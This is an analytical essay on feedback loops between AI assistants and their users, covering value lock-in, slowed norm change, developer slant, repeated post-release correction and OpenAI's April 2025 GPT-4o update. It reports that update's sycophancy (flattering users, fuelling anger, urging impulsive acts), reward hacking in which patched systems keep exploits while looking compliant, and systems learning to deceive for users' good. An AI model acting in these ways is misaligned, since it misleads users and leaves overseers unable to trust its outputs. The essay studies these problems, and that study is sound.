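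Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when its user is far from the environment. In their simulations, this let users adapt after a shock. But the rule depends on that distance, which a real developer can't observe, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it would need proxy signals.

### When the norms slow down as well

So far the environment moves independently of what people think. Social norms depend partly on the people who hold them, so an extension of the model pulls E towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed at which norms change is then

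(outside pressure) / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

If κ and w are both 0.05, norms move at half the speed of the outside pressure when assistants have no influence, and at one-seventh of the pressure's speed when α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because people slow down institutions, which then give people less to adapt to.

The slowdown is also harder to detect. If the outside pressure equals the earlier drift, users at α = 0.5 would be only 0.034 behind the prevailing norms, compared with 0.02 without influence. A survey comparing people's values with current norms would show little difference, because the norms have stayed close to those values. To see the effect, a researcher would need to know how fast the norms would have changed without the influence.

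### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, an assistant that follows its user's values closely earns her trust and so influences her more. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations in which people and language models shift each other's opinions, raises a similar concern that agents which consistently over-align with users could become personal echo chambers. But the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories did so by arguing against people's views, so an assistant can influence people without matching them closely. Influence also doesn't always move people towards their past views.

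An assistant could also help people learn about the world. If using an assistant doubled w to 0.1, the lag at α = 0.1 would be 0.04, the same as with no influence. An assistant could instead hinder learning, because people may see the world largely through their assistants. In an extension of the model where the user learns from an equal mixture of E and M, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the gap between user and assistant stays at 0.02.

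*MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember earlier conversations, examines how memory reduces the variety of their answers. It uses fixed conversation histories, so it can't show whether this loss of variety grows as people keep using an assistant.

A second assumption is that a community has one best set of norms at each moment, and that moving towards it is good. Tomašev and colleagues list this among the model's limits. If norms drift towards weaker protection of human rights, a user anchored to her old values scores badly, although her resistance might stop the drift. The equations are the same whether her lag is a harm or a safeguard, so that judgement has to come from outside the model.

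The basic model also gives assistants no slant. In practice, developers train them on written principles and on ratings from particular groups of people. Tomašev and colleagues cite 2023 research by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. Another extension therefore adds a fixed set of developer values, C, which pulls every assistant towards it.

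Suppose two communities have their best norms at +1 and −1, with C halfway between them at 0. If α is 0.1 and C pulls on each assistant as strongly as its user does, members of the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if the communities never meet. Without any assistants, ordinary social contact at the default strength would bring them to +0.33 and −0.33. Contact and slant together would bring them to +0.25 and −0.25.

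A developer can detect this slant, unlike the lag, by comparing assistants with users. In the case without social contact, the assistants would be at +0.25 and −0.25, each 0.25 away from its users.

### Lock-in through double counting

In the DeepMind model, experience eventually prevails because people always give it the same weight. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how experience could lose its weight over time, so that a population settles permanently on a false belief.

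In one model, many people and one assistant estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person makes a noisy observation and reports an overall belief to the assistant, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports. They therefore count the same observations again and become overconfident, and the assistant then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

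Let a be the weight the assistant gives to each person's stated confidence, and b the weight each person gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. With n people, the group locks in to a false belief if

n × a × b > 1.

Each time evidence passes from people to the assistant and back, its weight is multiplied by this product. With 100 people and a = b = 0.2, the product is 4, so after five trips the earliest observations have gained more than a thousandfold in weight. New observations enter with ordinary weight, which is too little to correct the errors in the first few, so those errors become permanent. If the product is below 1, recycled evidence fades and the group converges on the truth.

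Qiu and colleagues consider the condition weak because, with 100 people, a and b need only exceed 0.1, but this assumes that the assistant adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged the reports instead, a would be 0.01, and lock-in would require b above 1, meaning that people trust the assistant's stated confidence more than their own. Lock-in also requires b above 1 for a single user whose personal assistant takes her confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

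The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value. Many norms have no true value, so for them the model can at most explain why opinions stop changing, not whether people have settled on a wrong answer. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was played by the same model and had access to all their opinions. In each case, the group converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents received no new evidence and the convergence may partly reflect the language model's own leanings.

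### Evidence from real conversations

The more interesting test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

If the models made people's ideas more alike, variety should fall over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly agreed, but the results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo version were mixed.

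They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't come from new users arriving. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

This is evidence that something changed when new versions arrived, but Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why. A new version may be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask about even if it had never learned from users. The messages also show which subjects people raised with a chatbot, and someone can raise fewer moral questions without changing her mind on any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest randomized trials, possibly with a browser extension like the one used in the Google search experiment.

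Other findings suggest that people may counteract a loss of variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed human-AI networks balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions end up less polarized in mixed networks. That result is ambiguous, because less polarization can mean either that people understand each other better or that they have come to think alike.

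Recommender systems have been studied for longer, but the evidence on them is also unsettled. Qiu and colleagues report that some studies find echo chambers and others don't, and that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

### From asking for advice to delegating decisions

How much assistants influence people's norms depends on what people do with the answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term "AI delegation" only when someone bases an important decision on an AI system's answer with little checking or independent thought. Asking an assistant what a tenancy clause means doesn't necessarily count, but signing the lease because the assistant approved it probably does. In the models above, delegation would raise the weight people give to the assistant and lower the rate at which they learn for themselves.

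One proposed test for delegation is to give people advice that conflicts with their own view or an expert's, and record whether they follow it. Researchers could also measure whether repeated use makes people search less or ask for fewer second opinions. Having a person approve each decision doesn't rule out delegation, because someone with little time may accept whatever the system proposes.

When many people delegate to similar systems, their mistakes coincide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw on Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 work on "algorithmic monoculture", which showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each user more accurate. Suppose eleven doctors each independently misjudge 20% of cases. A majority of them will be wrong in about 1% of cases. If all eleven instead follow an assistant that misjudges 10%, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the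 majority is wrong in 10% of cases.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think this outcome is inevitable. They expect people's decisions to become most alike where a few providers dominate, their systems give similar advice and users have little access to other expertise. Different models, varied questions or distrust of algorithms would weaken the effect. An assistant may also be the best source of advice a person has. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may make a better decision with an assistant's help, though she has fewer ways to find out when the assistant is wrong.

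### Which norms should be the target

A common approach is to train assistants on people's present preferences, as shown by their ratings of a model's answers. This lets ordinary people affect how assistants behave, and new ratings can reflect new norms. Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" want to keep the disagreements that averaging ratings removes, for instance by letting a model present several reasonable views or adopt a given community's perspective. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that human preferences varied much more than the answers of various language models.

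Ratings that represent everyone's preferences don't show whether assistants helped create those preferences, and they cover only one moment in time. In the DeepMind model, even assistants that track their users closely can slow changes in those users' preferences, so more frequent or more representative surveys would not by themselves reveal the delay.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences for different reasons. People say they want accurate and honest assistants, but often reward answers that agree with them. Majorities can also support harmful practices. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. An assistant that followed local opinion would have to endorse physical punishment in the countries where most adults hold that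 view.

They propose aiming for standards that people aspire to. The assistant should solve the user's problem competently, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. As long as it meets these requirements, it should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation. They argue that honesty has to be a fixed limit because a system trained only for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

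One objection is that the floor reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part can be tested by something other than popularity. A forecast, for instance, can turn out wrong however many people liked it. Such tests help in a feedback loop because the facts about a vaccine don't change when an assistant shifts opinion about it. But the floor leaves most questions about norms open. Assistants would still adapt to what people currently think about those questions, so the loop would remain.

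A more ambitious version would rely on what people would want after reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what humanity would want if it were more knowledgeable, rational and united. This could in principle correct for an assistant's influence. Kazeev and Phan object that someone would first have to work out in full what humanity would want. The evidence would also have to come largely from people whom assistants may already have influenced.

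Others propose that people settle the norms together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that preferences are only a proxy for values and reasons, and that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards. In the 2024 project Collective Constitutional AI, researchers took the principles for training a language model from public deliberation. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

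Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiation among people with harmful values could give those values official approval. They argue that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad results, and note that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. Supporters of deliberation could answer that someone also has to choose the floor. The two sides are closer than they seem, because Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it.

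A deliberated standard can also become outdated. At the drift used above, principles that the public revises every 100 steps would fall up to 0.2 behind, almost as far as users at α = 0.5. Kolt and colleagues argue that rules for AI should adapt to new information while preserving society's overarching goals. They note that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, allow revision but don't specify what information should trigger it. User complaints would be a poor trigger here, since the users furthest behind may be as satisfied as everyone else.

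## Whether repeated correction of a deployed AI system converges

Developers go on correcting AI systems after release. They deploy a version, collect reports of its failures, fix what they can and deploy it again. If people respond to each version, this is a form of repeated retraining, with θ standing for everything the developer can change, including filters and standing instructions as well as the model's parameters. The theory of retraining then gives an argument against relying on patches:

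1. The developer corrects a version using failures that occurred while people were using that version.
2. The corrected version changes what people do. Users bring it different requests, attackers look for other weaknesses, and evaluators get used to its style.
3. The corrected version therefore fails in ways that the old reports didn't contain, and the developer has to correct it again.
4. This ends only at a stable version, one whose own failures call for no further change. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that such a version exists, that the developer will reach it, or that it is a good one.

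According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, retraining in general helps for a while, but the same problem soon returns, and meanwhile the deployer is using a model that isn't optimal.

Evaluators belong in step 2 even when they are AI models. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI models increasingly evaluate the safety of other AI models, which could start new feedback loops. For example, if a developer trains a grading model on text from the assistant it grades, the grader may learn to treat the assistant's habits as normal.

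### What failure reports show

Repeated correction can lead to a good stable version, a poor stable version, a cycle or runaway change. Suppose, as in the earlier one-number example, that a developer can set an assistant's warmth to any number θ, and that users accustomed to warmth θ come to want 1 + bθ. The developer starts at 0 and gives each new version the warmth that users of the previous version wanted.

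| Outcome | b | Gap between wanted and actual warmth, version by version | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Fewer each time, always "too cold" |
| Cycles | −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Equally many, alternately "too cold" and "too warm" |
| Runs away | 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 | More each time, always "too cold" |

A developer who records what each complaint is about can recognize the cycle and the runaway process. The top row, where warmth settles at 2, is harder to interpret because the stable version could be good or poor. Suppose a warmth of 1 serves people best. The second version has that warmth, but some users still find it too cold, so the developer raises it to 1.5 and then 1.75. Complaints keep falling while the assistant gets worse. If 2 were best, the developer would see the same complaints while the assistant steadily improved.

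Reports can also fall because users report a smaller share of failures. Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of a million conversations and users report one failure in ten, which makes 2,000 reports. After an update it fails in 3%, but users notice and report only one failure in twenty. The developer now gets 1,500 reports, a quarter fewer, although failures have risen by half.

Users may report fewer failures because they trust the assistant more, because dissatisfied users have left, or because the failures are harder to spot. In simulations from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), patches often left an exploit working while the outputs looked more compliant.

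### How strong the feedback is

The convergence theorem requires ε to be below γ/β and doesn't cover neural networks or responses that build up over time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ε for a language model in public use, so a chatbot's developer can't check whether the condition holds.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, came closest to studying repeated correction of a deployed AI system. They trained a router to decide whether a small language model should answer a question in a fast mode or a slow one. For each question, the router drew a mode five times at random from its learned probabilities, and the language model answered each time. The mode that produced the best-scoring answer became the label for training the next router. A router that favours the slow mode gives that mode more chances to produce the best-scoring answer,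 so each router partly determines the next one's training data.

Near the stable router, a small change in the deployed router changed the next one by only about 0.066 times as much. This number is the local slope of the retraining map G, not ε, and the theorem bounds it by εβ/γ. It implies very weak feedback, but the questions and the way each mode answered them stayed the same throughout, and no human users took part, so the figure doesn't show how people would respond to a new assistant. In a simulation designed to have strong feedback, the slope was 0.57. Gao and colleagues note that the strength of feedback in real applications is generally unknown, though their method can estimate the slope from deployment data under certain assumptions.

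### Reasons to expect corrections to work

Corrections may still settle when a developer can't meet the convergence conditions, as gradient descent did in the credit simulation. Convergence guarantees can also be conservative. In the router experiment, Gao and colleagues needed 55 rounds of retraining under a worst-case bound to be sure that the router was near the stable one. At the measured local rate, three rounds would shrink the distance to the stable router more than 3,000-fold.

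Retraining can also succeed under strong feedback. When only the ranking of items matters, the platform can rescale its forecasts to the same overall size after each round, which Hardt offers as an alternative to his penalty on large predictions. He proves that when feedback is positive and equally strong for every item, the rescaled forecasts approach the ranking by quality from almost any starting point. If clicks depend 90% on how the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, his measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

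This result would help the developer of an assistant if part of the feedback didn't depend on the assistant and the rest affected all behaviours alike, but the developer can't safely assume either condition. Exposure to flattery might make people approve of it more, while exposure to correct arithmetic probably has no such effect. Repeated correction could then favour flattery over accuracy.

A simpler objection is that many failures don't depend on anyone's response. If an assistant names the wrong capital of Australia, correcting it doesn't change the right answer. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, 800 about factual errors and 200 about successful attacks. Each update fixes half of the remaining errors, while attackers replace every trick the developer blocks. After four updates, 250 reports remain, 50 about errors and 200 about attacks. Correction has worked for most of the original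 failures, but attacks are as common as at the start and now make up 80% of the reports.

Users may check an assistant's answers less often as it becomes more accurate. If its error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but users trust it more and so check 25% of its answers instead of 75%, the share of answers that are both wrong and unchecked rises from 1% to 1.5%.

Developers can also anticipate responses, for instance by attacking their own patches before release. The mistake bounds for strategic classification show that a learner that knows people's possible moves can limit its errors. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), repeatedly attacking and repairing the guides used to score answers cut a new exploit's average lead over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. This is good evidence that repeated correction can work against an attacker the developer controls,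 but outside attackers may try things the test attacker never did.

Given these objections, the argument is strongest for behaviours such as flattery, where the system influences the people whose reports are supposed to correct it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

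OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

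Tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could tell from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

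The case shows one half of the loop, in which users' reactions enter training and change the model. The A/B test was a poor check on this because it also largely measured whether users approved. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

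OpenAI's account doesn't cover the other half of the loop, in which the model changes its users and so the next round of feedback. People used the update for only a few days, and neither report gives evidence that it changed what they wanted. Poorly weighted rewards could have produced the same flattery even if nobody's tastes changed. To test for such a change, OpenAI would have had to keep a random group of users on the update for some months, then ask that group and other users to rate the same answers. That would be hard to justify with a model known to encourage impulsive actions.

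The rollback also shows that a developer can stop following the retraining rule. The rule always moves to the model that best fits the latest data, but OpenAI's staff decided that the latest model was a mistake and restored the previous one.

Going back is harder after users have adapted. In the warmth example with b = 0.5, people used to a warmth of 1.75 want 1.875. If the developer returns to 1, the best value, the gap between the warmth they want and the warmth they get jumps from 0.125 to 0.875. Users complain about this gap, and it would be the largest since the first release, so the best version would look like the worst since then.

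OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. Both changes judge the model by more than users' immediate approval. OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction is less clearly an improvement because, as Carroll and colleagues showed, optimising over a longer horizon can reward a system for making people easier to satisfy.

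### Release and evaluation practices that damp the loop

Precautions take time and money, and not every behaviour needs them. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each use of a model as low, medium or high on how strongly its deployment changes the data and on how serious the consequences of that change are. Converting units would probably rate low on both scales, while personal advice could rate high. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

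#### Smaller and slower changes

A developer can choose to apply only part of each correction. As in the earlier examples, this stops the swings when people overreact, but it only slows a runaway process. It also makes known failures last longer. If people don't respond to a fault and each release removes half of what remains, about 3% of it is left after five releases, whereas a full correction would have removed it at once. It therefore makes sense to fix factual errors and security holes immediately and to change tone slowly.

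Acting slowly can also be dangerous. Kolt and colleagues argue that in complex systems, early action on limited information may prevent harm that later, better-informed action can't.

It is also hard to know in advance which changes are small. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that there is no such thing as a small launch. Releasing the update's changes one at a time might have shown at which step the flattery appeared, but would have required more releases and more testing.

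#### Waiting before judging

Suppose users complete half of their remaining adjustment to a new version each month. A one-week test would show only about 16% of their eventual response. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, about 80% of the response to one update would be visible before the next. The real speed of adjustment is unknown and could differ greatly between learning a new trick and coming to rely on an assistant for comfort, for example.

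Waiting leaves a faulty version in use for longer. It also gives outside events more time to affect the data, so the developer needs a held-out group to separate the effects of those events from the model's.

A developer who stops retraining too soon can't rely on ordinary margins of error. In Gao and colleagues' simulation with strong feedback, the 95% confidence interval around the first retrained model contained the stable value in only 4% of runs. The interval was accurate for a different value, the best fit to the first round of data.

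#### Evaluation by people who haven't used the system

Existing users may rate a version highly because it has shaped their expectations, or because the people who disliked it have left. A developer can check for this by asking people who have never used the assistant to judge the same answers. The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI considered after the GPT-4o case would not provide this check, because the volunteers would probably be keen users.

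Newcomers can like flattery too, so comparing their ratings with those of long-standing users is more informative than their ratings alone. Suppose newcomers prefer a new version half the time and long-standing users prefer it 65% of the time. Either using the assistant changed people's standards, or those who kept using it had different tastes from the start, and only random assignment can distinguish these explanations.

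Newcomers will also miss faults that appear after months of use, and they become harder to recruit as more people use assistants.

#### A fixed reference standard

A developer can score every version against a fixed standard as well as current feedback. In the warmth example, suppose the standard is 1 and the developer sets each new version halfway between the standard and what users want. If the current version's warmth is θ, the next version's is 1 + bθ/2. At b = 0.5, warmth settles at 1.33 instead of 2, and at b = 1.2 it settles at 2.5 instead of growing without limit.

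Hardt proves a stronger result for language models that train repeatedly on a mixture of their own output and text from an unchanging source. If that source supplies a tenth of each training set, the model's distance from it shrinks by a tenth per round and approaches zero. If the developer keeps all earlier data and the source supplies half of each addition, the distance still approaches zero, but only in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. The proof assumes that people don't favour some outputs over others when they choose what to keep. Such preferences can keep a model permanently away from the source text, as in the earlier example of a popular writing style.

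The main drawback of a fixed standard is that it becomes outdated. If users want a warmth of 2 because they have found good uses for a warmer assistant, keeping warmth near 1 denies them an improvement. Someone has to decide whether to follow the fixed standard or users' current preferences when they differ, and when to revise the fixed standard. If the developer revises it using current users' ratings, the new standard will also reflect any influence the assistant has had on those users. If the standard is a set of test questions, training may also produce a model that does well on those questions and badly on others.

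A written standard is also of little use unless somebody tests against it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but none of the company's release tests measured it.
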